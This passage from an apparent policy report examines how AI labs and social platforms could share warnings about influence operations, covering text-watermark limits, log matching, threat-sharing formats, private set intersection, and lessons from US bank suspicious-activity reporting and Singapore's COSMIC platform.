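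Short posts contain too few tokens for reliable watermark detection. Suppose the watermark raises the share of green tokens from the quarter expected by chance to half. A 300-token article would then have about 150 green tokens instead of 75, a gap of ten standard deviations. A 40-token comment would have about 20 instead of 10, but roughly 570 in every million human-written comments of that length would have at least 20 by chance. On a platform with millions of comments a day, that would produce many false matches. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports experiments only on texts of at least 300 tokens, or about 225 words, whereas Tech and Tariffs often ordered comments in bulk with tight character limits.

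Paraphrasing is an even bigger problem. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, was the first text watermark in production use, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). In the experiments of *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed SynthID's mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the researchers had first detected it, and removed every mark left by two other methods. The researchers used the version of SynthID in MarkLLM, a research toolkit. Even before paraphrasing, that version detected only 20% of watermarked texts, and it wrongly flagged 5.4% of human-written ones.

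*SAMark* (2026) reports that the SynthID watermark had a detection rate of 99% on unedited text, but only 44% and 25% in two paraphrasing tests. The paper's own method fell from 95% to 79% and 77% in the same tests. Watermarks that survive rewriting may therefore be possible, but providers would have to adopt them, and operators could still switch to open-weight models without watermarks.

Attackers can also forge a provider's watermark on text that a person wrote, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes a trade-off in which robust watermarks are inherently easier to forge. An operator could use a forged watermark to make a dissident's posts look machine-generated. Providers have no common watermark standard. Platforms are experimenting with their own marks, and TikTok was testing AI watermarking in November 2025, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update 26/11/2025*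 (2025).

A text watermark is probably most useful here for telling a platform which lab to ask. *VOW* (2026) describes a way for the platform to check a post against the provider's key without showing the provider the post. The method suits long articles that nobody has rewritten. It caught fewer than 10% of watermarked texts after they were paraphrased.

### What a platform could send a lab

OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with AI-generated posts on social media, which led it to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and a dozen Telegram channels. A platform could start many more such searches. The lab is better placed than the platform to match text, because it may still have the original wording along with the prompt, the time and the user's account.

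The platform would send the lab an account it already believes is fake, with the text and time of each post. The lab would remove links and hashtags, then search for the remaining text in what its models wrote in the days before each post. If several posts lead back to the same user, an investigator would read that user's chats and look for other personas, domains or work reports, which the lab could then send to the platform.

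A lab is much more likely to find a match if the platform sends a batch of posts instead of a single one. Suppose an operator leaves 5% of posts unedited and the lab can match only those. One post gives a 5% chance of a match, while 50 posts give a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of at least one. Real edits aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but sending more posts takes the platform almost no extra effort.

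The lab should search the model's answers first and be wary of matches in users' prompts. Many people paste a suspicious message into a chatbot to ask whether it is genuine, so a search of prompts would turn up many of the operation's potential victims. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams.

If a lab searches its logs for a post and finds no match, that is little evidence that the account is genuine. Operators spread their work across several companies' models, so the platform might have to ask several labs. And a lab that deletes its logs after a month can't trace older posts. Labs can also use their logs to connect cases across companies. After Anthropic published details of an operation in 2025, OpenAI linked it to the actor behind "A2Z", a network OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

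### Formats, labels and software

An email between two investigators is enough for a few cases a year, but a lab that wants to warn ten platforms at once needs a machine-readable format. The cybersecurity industry has already developed most of the components.

STIX, or Structured Threat Information Expression, is a format for threat data. The standards consortium OASIS maintains it and published a corrected edition, *STIX Version 2.1*, in 2025. A STIX file consists of objects, each with a type and an ID. One object might describe a campaign, another the suspected actor, and a third an indicator such as a domain, with the date from which it is valid and optionally an expiry date. Other objects record how these are related, for instance that the domain indicates the campaign. A companion protocol, TAXII, moves the files between servers.

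This structure is good for connecting cases, but it makes work for the sender. A practitioner who shares incident reports wrote in *TAXII Collection Template Definitions* (2026) that one of TAXII's major hurdles was the large number of linked objects a report requires, and suggested letting servers publish a template of what they expect. A small platform with no threat team would need such a template.

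DISARM, a catalogue of influence tactics, gives providers and platforms a shared vocabulary. Volunteers began work on it in 2017 and launched it in 2019 as AMITT. Each technique has a number that means the same thing in every language. T0002, for example, covers organizing people around pro-state messaging, according to DISARM Project's *Techniques*. DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* describes how World Health Organization staff in Europe used the numbers to coordinate against anti-vaccination campaigns without translating text. The catalogue also lists possible responses, which include censorship because some governments practice it. The foundation advises caution with that list, and a platform would do better to use only the techniques.

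Analysts still have to decide which technique a post fits, and they may disagree. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Toledano and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that look for manipulative behavior and assign it DISARM categories. On two datasets that practitioners had labeled, the agents found more than 30 Russian bot accounts that manual analysis had missed. This could reduce the labor considerably, though any labeling errors could be shared just as easily as correct labels.

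MISP is free software for storing and exchanging such records. Each organization can run its own server, and the servers pass records to one another under rules the sender sets. When a new record arrives, MISP flags any domain or address that also appears in older ones. Recipients can mark an indicator as seen or as a false positive, which gives the sender feedback, and the server can lower an indicator's score as it ages. MISP can also load the DISARM techniques, so a lab could attach both a domain and a technique to one record.

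The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) tells recipients how far they may pass a record on:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
| --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Staff of the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organization's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
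| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

STIX carries the current labels through an extension, according to an OASIS committee note. The labels have no legal force of their own. They specify who may read a warning but not what a reader may do with it, which was also unclear in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. A separate set of labels, the Permissible Actions Protocol, partly fills this gap. It specifies, for example, whether recipients may only check their own logs or may also take action that the operator would notice.

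OASIS has also started the Defending Against Disinformation Common Data Model (DAD-CDM), a project to adapt these standards to influence operations. It builds on STIX and DISARM and leaves analysts to decide what counts as disinformation (OASIS 2023). It aims to share data at "machine speed and scale" (OASIS, *DAD CDM*). But none of the 13 organizations that led and funded the project at its launch operated a large social platform or a leading AI model. They were mostly specialist analysis firms and nonprofits. Unless the companies that hold the evidence take part, a common standard would mainly help outside researchers exchange what they can already see.

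### A sample record

A record about the Burke Institute might look like this in plain words. It uses details that OpenAI published, but the layout is invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Sender and date | A model provider, August 25, 2026 |
| Handling | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Campaign | A network that promotes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute |
| Operators | Very likely in Russia; the sender cannot name an agency |
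| Domain | The institute's website, first registered in February 2025; check again in six months |
| Accounts | Those with the institute's name on X, Facebook, LinkedIn and Substack; the Telegram channel "Lahme Ente" |
| Tactics | Copies real research under false names; uses apparent ordinary users who mostly post the institute's articles; replies to real Substack users and asks them to follow |
| Basis | ChatGPT users generated the social media posts and the logos of a dozen Telegram channels; the model did not write the website's articles |
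| Caution | Do not assume that the listed experts took part; the role of several people in Israel is unknown |
| Request | Look for accounts that share logins, devices or payments; report reach and any mistakes |

A computer could import the domain and the account names in seconds. The caution is the hardest to automate because it is a sentence someone has to read, and a platform's software could easily keep the indicators and drop the notes.

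### Comparing lists without handing them over

A lab may be unwilling or legally unable to send a platform the email addresses of everyone it suspects. One apparent solution is to send hashes of the addresses instead. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length code. The same address always gives the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. The platform hashes its own users' addresses and looks for matching codes.

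A recipient can recover hashed identifiers by guessing, and phone numbers are very easy to guess. The North American format allows about 6.4 billion numbers. A single high-end graphics card can compute around 20 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a common function, so it could hash every possible number in under a second and match the results to the shared hashes. A deliberately slow function helps only somewhat. If each hash took a tenth of a second, 1,000 processor cores would still finish in about a week. Adding a secret value to each number before hashing stops outsiders from guessing, but the recipient needs the same secret to compare hashes and can still guess. Email addresses are somewhat harder, although anyone can start with the billions of addresses in leaked databases.

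Private set intersection avoids this problem. Two parties compare lists and learn which entries they have in common, and essentially nothing else except the length of the lists. In one common version, each company has a secret number that it never shares:

1. The lab turns each email address into a number, raises it to the power of its secret, divides by a large prime and keeps the remainder. It sends these remainders to the platform.
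2. The platform does the same to them with its own secret and returns them in the same order.
3. The platform also sends the lab its own users' addresses, raised to the platform's secret. The lab raises those to its secret.
4. Every address has now gone through both secrets. The order doesn't matter, so an address on both lists gives the same result, and the lab can see which of its entries match.

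Suppose the prime is 23, an address becomes 4, the lab's secret is 3 and the platform's is 5. The lab calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The platform raises 18 to the power of 5 and divides by 23, which leaves 3. If the platform goes first, it calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and the lab raises 12 to the power of 3, which also leaves 3. Real systems use far larger numbers so that neither company can work out the other's secret. Because the platform doesn't know the lab's secret, it can't test guesses against the lab's list, as it could with plain hashes.

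The lab can then give the platform only the addresses that matched. For a platform with 3 billion accounts, step 3 means sending about 96 gigabytes at 32 bytes per address, which is inconvenient but feasible. The two companies also have to format addresses the same way before they start, since a difference in capitalization would cause a match to be missed.

Private set intersection can't check whether an entry belongs on the list. A lab could add the addresses of a thousand journalists and learn which of them have accounts on the platform, and a government might press it to do so. Limiting the list's length and having outsiders audit it would reduce this risk. If a lab has firmly tied a handful of addresses to an operation, sending them directly is simpler and exposes few other people. The cryptography is more useful for longer lists of addresses with weaker evidence against them, since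 most of the people on those lists may be innocent.

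## What happened when banks were required to report their suspicions?

Labs and platforms could use any of these methods to pass on a warning, but they mostly decide for themselves whether to send one. US banks, by contrast, have had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury since 1996 whenever a transaction meets a legal standard of suspicion. Three decades of filings give some idea of how the quality of warnings changes when companies can be penalized for not sending them.

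### From alert to report

Suppose a shop owner deposits $9,600 in cash on Monday and $9,700 on Wednesday. The bank's software flags the deposits for an analyst because both fall just short of $10,000. Above that amount, a bank must file a currency transaction report, a routine notice that implies no suspicion, and splitting up cash to avoid the notice is a crime called structuring. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, confirmed that such deposits alone don't oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). But if the teller noted that the owner asked how much cash a customer can deposit without paperwork, the bank has reason to suspect structuring and must file a SAR.

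Under the general rule, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime or the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The phrase "reason to suspect" means a bank can break the law by missing something it should have noticed.

The bank has 30 days to file from the day it detects facts that may justify a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The form has fields for names, accounts and amounts, and a free-text narrative where the analyst explains what happened and why it looks wrong. If the activity continues after a first report on day 30, the bank can follow FinCEN's long-standing suggestion to watch the account until day 120 and file again by day 150.

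The bank may not tell the shop owner about the SAR. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing and endanger the people who file. The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. So the bank may ask where the cash came from, or tell the owner that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal the SAR. The regulators accept that a well-informed customer might guess that one was filed. Because the underlying facts are not covered, banks also have some room to share information with one another.

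Federal law also gives the bank what FinCEN's filing instructions call "complete protection from civil liability" for its reports, so a customer has little prospect of suing over a mistaken one. Failing to report is much riskier for the bank, because regulators issue fines for that but not for reporting an innocent customer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind these reports. This was FinCEN's largest such penalty against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

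### Who uses the reports

Financial firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day in the latest year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. Routine cash reports are a separate and much larger stream, with 21.5 million filed in 2025. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5.4% of a decade's cash reports through FinCEN's portal. That figure does not apply to SARs, though critics often lump the two kinds of report together.

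The best-known estimate for suspicious activity reports (SARs) comes from the banks. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 members about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. Together, those figures suggest roughly one follow-up for every 625 alerts. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this and related compliance work and spent about $2.4 billion on it.

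The 96% of SARs that drew no follow-up may still have been useful, because an investigator can read a SAR in FinCEN's database, learn what they need and never contact the bank. The survey's sponsors also want lighter rules. But follow-up is nearly the only sign a bank gets that anyone has read its reports, and it is rare enough to explain why bankers complain.

Government agencies report much higher numbers, mostly because they count something else.

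| Measure | Figure | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax-crime cases in which agents searched the reports, 2025 | 94% | Agents routinely check the database |
| New tax-crime cases whose main subject had a SAR on file, 2025 | 79.7% | Someone had already reported the suspect |
| FBI complex financial crime investigations linked to a SAR or cash report, 2025 | 38.8% | A report and an active case have a subject in common |
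| New tax-crime cases that originated from a report of any kind, 2025 | 11.7% | The report came first |
| SARs that drew questions from law enforcement, 2017 | 4% (median bank) | An investigator contacted the bank |

The 94% figure is much higher than the 11.7% figure because it includes cases that used a report but didn't start with one. For example, a former business partner might tip off the tax agency about the shop owner, and an agent might then search the database and find three SARs. The case would count as one in which agents searched the reports and one whose main subject had a SAR, even though the tip started it. A SAR might have revealed an account that nobody knew about or only confirmed the owner's address, and the published figures don't distinguish between these.

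Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that only cases that began with a bank's report can justify the reporting system. If reports mostly help once police already have a suspect, Anthony says, police could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. Anthony estimates that reports started around 275 of the roughly 2,631 cases the tax agency's criminal investigators opened in 2025, a total Anthony estimated by averaging earlier years.

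The estimate is about right for suspicious activity reports (SARs), but Anthony describes it as covering all the reports. FinCEN's 11.7% includes every kind of filing, and SARs account for 89.3% of that, so about 308 cases began with a report of any kind and 275 with a SAR. The 275 should therefore be compared with the 4.8 million SARs, not with the 28.7 million reports in Anthony's title, most of which are routine cash notices. That still gives only one tax case for about every 17,500 SARs. The figure covers a single agency, though 464 can search the database. Anthony reasonably objects that FinCEN doesn't publish how many FBI cases began with a report.

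A weakness of the warrant argument is that an agent has to know which bank to ask. A SAR from an unexpected bank can point to an account the agent would never have looked for. Without SARs, police could still have FinCEN ask nearly 14,000 institutions whether they hold accounts for a named suspect, but only if they already had a suspect and credible evidence of laundering or terrorism.

Investigators mostly value the reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Most often, these users found them helpful for identifying new subjects, a benefit that would be missed by counting only the cases that began with a report. IRS investigators also take part in teams in 94 federal court districts that review the reports and hand out leads. IRS (2026) credits these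 teams with seizing $385.4 million in assets over three years. It also cites a 98% conviction rate in its cases that used reports, but gives no rate for cases without them, so the figure is little evidence that the reports helped.

### A system with little feedback

The evidence is unclear partly because no one tracks what happens to reports after banks file them. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that agencies count their own convictions and forfeitures but that no complete government-wide data exist. It recommended that the Justice Department lead work on a common method. Justice tried this through a multi-agency drug and organized crime task force program, which the Attorney General terminated in September 2025. The recommendation remains open.

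FinCEN surveys the people who use its data. About 1,400 responded in fiscal 2025, and 91% of those who search the reports called them valuable. But only 2% to 10% of recipients replied to FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022, and people who rarely use the database have little reason to respond. FinCEN now attaches a warning about response rates to the results.

Banks get even less feedback. The 46 representatives of financial firms and trade groups whom GAO interviewed suggested more updates on priority threats and tips on writing better suspicious activity reports. Some of the lack of feedback is unavoidable because police can't discuss a live investigation with every bank that contributed to it. In March 2025, IRS investigators announced CI-FIRST, a program meant to give banks usable feedback on their filings, but it is too new to judge.

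Examiners, who check whether a bank followed the rules, comment on its reporting more regularly than anyone else. A bank that wants to improve its reports therefore learns what examiners like, which may have little to do with what detectives need. Credit unions described this pressure in a survey by their trade association, NAFCU. CUInsight's *NAFCU’s June Economic & CU Monitor focuses on BSA examinations, SAR filings* reports that 45% of respondents file suspicious activity reports (SARs) "defensively", to protect themselves.

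### The "crying wolf" model

Defensive filing is a predictable result of the penalties. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of it. A bank pays to check a transfer and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer, on a form too short to convey everything it knows. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transfers. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transfer the bank didn't report, but never for a false alarm.

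In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. The check flags 180 transfers as suspicious, half of them innocent, and clears 820, of which 10 are laundering. Each check costs the bank $18 and each report costs $100. A successful prosecution is worth $10,000 to the public. The cost of investigating a transfer rises steeply with the chance of success, reaching about $3,000 for certainty. If the bank reports only the 180 suspicious transfers, the government does best by investigating hard enough to catch 82% of the laundering among them and 2% among the rest.

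A transfer that looks clean has a 10 in 820 chance of being laundering, and the chance that the government would find out is 2%, so a bank that doesn't report it has a 1 in 4,100 risk of a fine. With a fine of $50,000 for each missed case, staying silent costs the bank about $12 on average, so a $100 report isn't worth it. With a fine of $500,000, the average cost is $122, so the bank reports this transfer and every other one.

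| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers among those reported | Launderers caught, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under about $2,400 | Doesn't bother to check | 0 | None | 16 |
| $20,000 to $410,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 180 | 50% | 74 |
| Over $410,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 16 |

(Between $2,400 and $20,000 the model has no stable outcome in which each side sticks to one choice.)

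If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the government has no more information than if the bank had reported none. It can only spread its effort evenly, so it catches 16 launderers instead of 74. The highest fines are worse than no fines, because the bank also pays for checks and paperwork that help nobody.

Takáts's main remedy is a moderate fine, high enough that the bank monitors transactions but low enough that it doesn't report everything. He also proposes a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others harder to notice and the bank doesn't take that into account. In the example, a $100 fee would double the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything, to $820,000. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without removing the incentive. Another proposal is a fine-free period for banks that report well.

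Two results are less obvious. Fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and a bank that misses something is already more likely to be caught. Cheap reporting can also make fines ineffective. In the example, if software cut the cost of a report to less than $2.50, any fine large enough to make the bank check transfers would also make it report them all.

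Takáts points out that annual growth in SARs from banks and similar institutions more than doubled after 2001, from about 20,000 extra reports a year to about 45,000, while fines rose. Money laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. This is consistent with the model, but prosecutions may have fallen simply because agents moved to terrorism cases after the September 11 attacks. The best evidence against the model comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared what banks filed before and after on-site inspections. The inspections led to more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

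The Italian result is consistent with the model, which also predicts that pressure helps up to a point, but that point is hard to locate. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) describes a possible trade-off between making fewer errors and deterring criminals. US banks are clearly far from the extreme case, since the large ones dismissed 24 of every 25 alerts in 2017, but the credit union survey suggests that they may still be past the point where more pressure helps.

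### Attempts to cut low-value reports

The Treasury now largely agrees that banks file too much. With its guidance of October 9, 2025, FinCEN (2025) published a statement that the department wants to "de-prioritize low-value activity". Besides the point about deposits near $10,000, the guidance told banks that they need not separately check whether the activity has continued after a SAR, or document a decision not to file. Structuring was a sensible place to start, because in the Bank Policy Institute's survey it accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded alert types, but only 3,545 structuring SARs led to questions from law enforcement.

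Bankers have been slow to drop the follow-up reviews and memos that new guidance lets them skip. *From Guidance to Action* (2025), by the compliance software company Verafin, describes a panel of bankers who agreed to keep their reviews, partly because the existing routine works as a kind of safe harbor. *New SAR guidance*, by the consultancy Wipfli, points out that regulators had repeatedly ordered penalized banks to keep better records of decisions not to file. A compliance officer who remembers those orders will probably keep writing the memos. The guidance also changed no legal requirement, so banks that drop these steps are relying on examiners to behave differently. The examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, now directs examiners to the new guidance.

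A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would go further. Once a bank had properly set up its program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. FinCEN (2026) describes this as a shift away from a "check-the-box" exercise. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, proposed matching changes in July. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

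In Takáts's terms, the proposal would lower the expected fine for minor failures, keep it high for serious ones, and add no fee for filing. Nobody can yet tell whether any of this is working, because fiscal 2025, which had 4.8 million SARs, ended nine days before the guidance came out.

The labor involved in filing could reduce the number of reports even if penalties stayed the same. FinCEN has estimated 1.98 hours per SAR, while 15 large banks told the Bank Policy Institute that it takes 21.41 hours. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* puts the gap at about tenfold. The banks have an interest in a high number, but even by FinCEN's figure, a SAR takes much more work than an automated message. That work is annoying for banks, but it is also the main thing limiting the flood of reports in Takáts's model.

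### What carries over to AI companies

Fear of blame would easily carry over from banks to AI labs. Labs currently share tips about influence operations by choice, so they are more likely to send too few warnings than too many. That could change quickly after a scandal, because a lab would look terrible if it had known about an operation and told nobody, but diligent if it had sent a platform 10,000 vague warnings. Proposals to make reporting mandatory would add legal penalties to the embarrassment.

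Reporting would also be much cheaper for labs than for banks. A bank's analyst spends hours on a SAR, but a lab could have its own model write a warning about each flagged account for a few cents. Takáts finds that no fine works in this situation. A platform could limit how many urgent warnings it accepts from each lab in a month. Like the reporting fee, this would force the lab to choose which warnings to send as urgent.

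The lack of feedback is easier to fix between companies than between banks and police. A criminal case can take years and depends on secrecy, whereas a platform can often tell within days whether an account is fake. After the Burke Institute tip, OpenAI could read what Meta had removed, which is more than most banks learn about a SAR. A lab that received this kind of feedback on every warning could learn which of its signals were worth sending.

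A bank can file a SAR and leave the account open, so the customer notices nothing, but a lab that bans an operator's account alerts the operator. A lab that wants a platform to see the rest of the network undisturbed would have to warn the platform before the ban and accept that the operator keeps using its model in the meantime. Unlike banks, labs can publish their cases afterwards and let outsiders check them.

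Money laundering is a crime, so a judge could in principle decide whether a bank's suspicion was right, though most SARs never reach a courtroom. Influence operations often break no law. The "Data Center Bandwagon" comments about electricity bills, for example, would have been unremarkable from a real American. Platforms remove an operation's accounts for breaking their own rules against fake identities, and those rules differ between platforms. A lab that judged its warnings by what platforms removed would partly be learning each platform's rules, because there are no court verdicts to compare the warnings with.

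Labs also have no equivalent of the $5,000 threshold. A bank can ignore small sums fairly safely, but the size of an influence operation's output has little to do with its effect. Most of the fake comments that labs have found drew almost no response, while Dark Clark's forged emails to schools in Lima became part of a dispute in Poland. A lab would have to decide whether an operation was worth reporting before knowing whether it would have any effect.

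Finally, banks must verify who their customers are. A suspicious activity report usually names someone, and an investigator can look that person up in a database that already holds reports from other banks. But an AI lab may have only an email address created the same week and a login through a VPN.

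## What happened when banks were allowed to warn one another?

A SAR goes to the government, so it doesn't warn other banks. If the shop owner's bank closes the account over the cash deposits, the owner can open a new one at a bank that doesn't know about them. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, lets the old bank tell the new one what it knows and protects it from lawsuits for doing so. This is the closest thing in finance to an AI lab warning a platform, because the companies share information directly and voluntarily.

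### How Section 314(b) works

The rule, published as eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, sets these conditions:

1. **Registration.** Both banks send a notice to FinCEN. Each notice lasts a year.
2. **Checking the other party.** Before sharing, the old bank takes reasonable steps to confirm that the new bank has registered, for example by looking it up on FinCEN's list.
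3. **A permitted purpose.** The old bank must suspect possible money laundering or terrorist activity. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) explained that a reasonable basis for the belief is enough, even if the bank has not reached a firm conclusion.
4. **Limited use.** The new bank may use the information to identify and report laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to accept the customer or a transaction, or to meet its anti-laundering duties. It may not use it for marketing.
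5. **Security.** Both banks need procedures to keep the information confidential. The ones they already use for customer data under federal privacy law will do.

A bank that meets these conditions is protected from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer. It loses that protection if it lets its registration lapse or skips the check.

The new bank may also decline to answer the old bank's questions. But if the exchange gives the new bank reason to suspect the shop owner, it must file its own SAR, so accepting a warning can create work and legal risk.

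The ban on revealing a SAR also applies between banks, though banks filing one jointly can discuss it freely. Datos Insights' *Breaking Down Barriers* advises bankers to call a customer "questionable" rather than "suspicious" when talking to another bank, because "suspicious" could hint that a report exists.

Only financial institutions can join a sharing association, so a social platform that noticed scammers recruiting people to move stolen money could not become a member. An outside company can, however, run an association for its members.

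### How much banks use it

FinCEN counts the suspicious activity reports (SARs) whose narratives mention Section 314(b). The figures come from the 2019 and 2020 editions of its *Information Sharing Insights* and from its annual reviews for fiscal 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Registered institutions | Institutions citing 314(b) in SARs | SARs mentioning 314(b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Not given | 1,033 | 14,997 |
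| 2019 | Over 7,000 | 1,236 | 15,861 |
| 2020 | Over 7,000 | 1,523 | 17,384 |
| Fiscal 2024 | Over 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Over 7,200 | Over 1,690 | Over 65,480 |

The 48,223 SARs in fiscal 2024 were about 1% of that year's total, and the share rose to about 1.4% in fiscal 2025. Mentions have nearly quadrupled since 2020, but the number of institutions making them has grown by only about a tenth. Much of the increase may come from a few large banks, since the ten biggest filers produced about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024.

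The 1% figure is a poor measure of how often banks share information. FinCEN encourages banks to mention 314(b) in their reports but doesn't require it, so some sharing goes uncounted. If the new bank explains that the shop owner runs a weekly market stall and the old bank drops the matter, there may be no SAR to count, even though this is one of the best results sharing can produce.

The count can also be too high. According to FinCEN's 2019 notes, it includes cases where a bank asked a question, got no reply and filed anyway. If two banks file separately after one conversation, the count rises by two. Many SARs concern activity at a single bank, where there may be nobody useful to ask, so the share of SARs that involve sharing would be far below 100% even in a perfect system.

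None of this shows whether the warnings were right. FinCEN does publish a few success stories, but they are selected from a very large pool. Among the cases that police nominated for its 2020 awards, investigators had analyzed 13 SARs that mentioned 314(b), and all 13 indicated that another institution's answer had helped. For the 2021 awards there were 8 such SARs.

### Why banks hold back

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (2017) gives several reasons why banks held back from sharing. Banks worried about meeting the exact terms of the safe harbor and about breaking financial privacy laws. Some small banks wrongly believed that members had to answer every request. One regulator also said that a bank that learned how much money another bank's customer moved could use that to price its services and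 win the customer if the suspicion proved unfounded.

This evidence is old and secondhand. The auditors did most of their interviews in 2012 and 2013, and they heard about the banks' worries from regulators. They also found that FinCEN had asked police whether a separate, mandatory program was useful but had never asked banks whether 314(b) was.

Registration makes a bank eligible to receive warnings, but whether other banks send them also seems to depend on trust. According to Datos Insights, large banks readily share with others their own size but hesitate to share with smaller ones, whose privacy controls they are less sure of.

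### The 2026 fraud guidance

It was also unclear whether banks could share information about fraud, because Section 314(b) mentions money laundering and terrorism but not fraud. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced new FinCEN guidance that banks may share information about suspected fraud. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) explains that fraud is one of the crimes whose proceeds people launder, so a bank that suspects fraud doesn't have to find laundered money before sharing. Banks may share information while a transaction is happening. They may also warn a bank that has no known connection to the suspect, in case the suspect applies for an account there.

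Much of this was already in the 2020 fact sheet, which listed fraud among the underlying crimes and allowed banks to share IP addresses and video footage. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* quotes Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator, who called the update "largely consistent" with FinCEN's earlier reading. He also pointed out that no court has tested the safe harbor, so nobody knows whether a judge would agree that it covers fraud. Banks welcomed the guidance but asked Congress to write the protection into law, since a later administration could rewrite a fact sheet.

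Sharing may also become less voluntary in practice. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) repeats that participation is voluntary. *Beyond AML*, by the law firm Sidley, interprets the same guidance as a sign that regulators now expect banks to use 314(b) more actively. If examiners start asking why a bank didn't share, some banks may send warnings mainly to protect themselves, as they already do with SARs. The latest usage figures end in September 2025, too early to show any effect of the guidance.

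### Singapore: six banks and rising thresholds

Singapore started much smaller. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, launched a platform called COSMIC on April 1, 2024. Devaraj and Wong (2024) reported in *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* that the law authorizing the sharing took effect the same day. The six members were DBS, OCBC, UOB, Standard Chartered, Citibank and HSBC, which had built the platform with MAS. They could share information about three risks in business banking: shell companies, abuse of trade finance, and money for weapons proliferation.

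A-Team Insight's *Monetary Authority of Singapore plans shared data platform to combat money laundering* describes a system in which banks share information only when a customer or transaction crosses a material risk threshold. The threshold has three levels. A bank that sees enough warning signs may ask another member about a customer. With stronger evidence, it may send information without a request. At the top level, when it is dropping or rejecting the customer, it may add them to a watchlist that all members can see.

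Banks could easily treat a watchlist as a blacklist. The Edge Singapore quotes advice that a bank should not end a relationship solely because of what it learned on COSMIC, even if the customer is on the watchlist. MAS also expects banks to let customers explain themselves first, so an exporter with an unusual but legitimate trade route has a chance to produce the shipping documents.

By August 2026, MAS considered the early results encouraging enough to expand COSMIC to more major banks and more kinds of crime over two years, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). Members had filed additional reports and closed what Fintech News Singapore calls "a significant number" of suspicious accounts. That phrase is too vague to show the scale, and the closures don't establish how many of those customers had done anything wrong.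 Sharing was voluntary at the start, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* describes a plan to make parts of it mandatory later.

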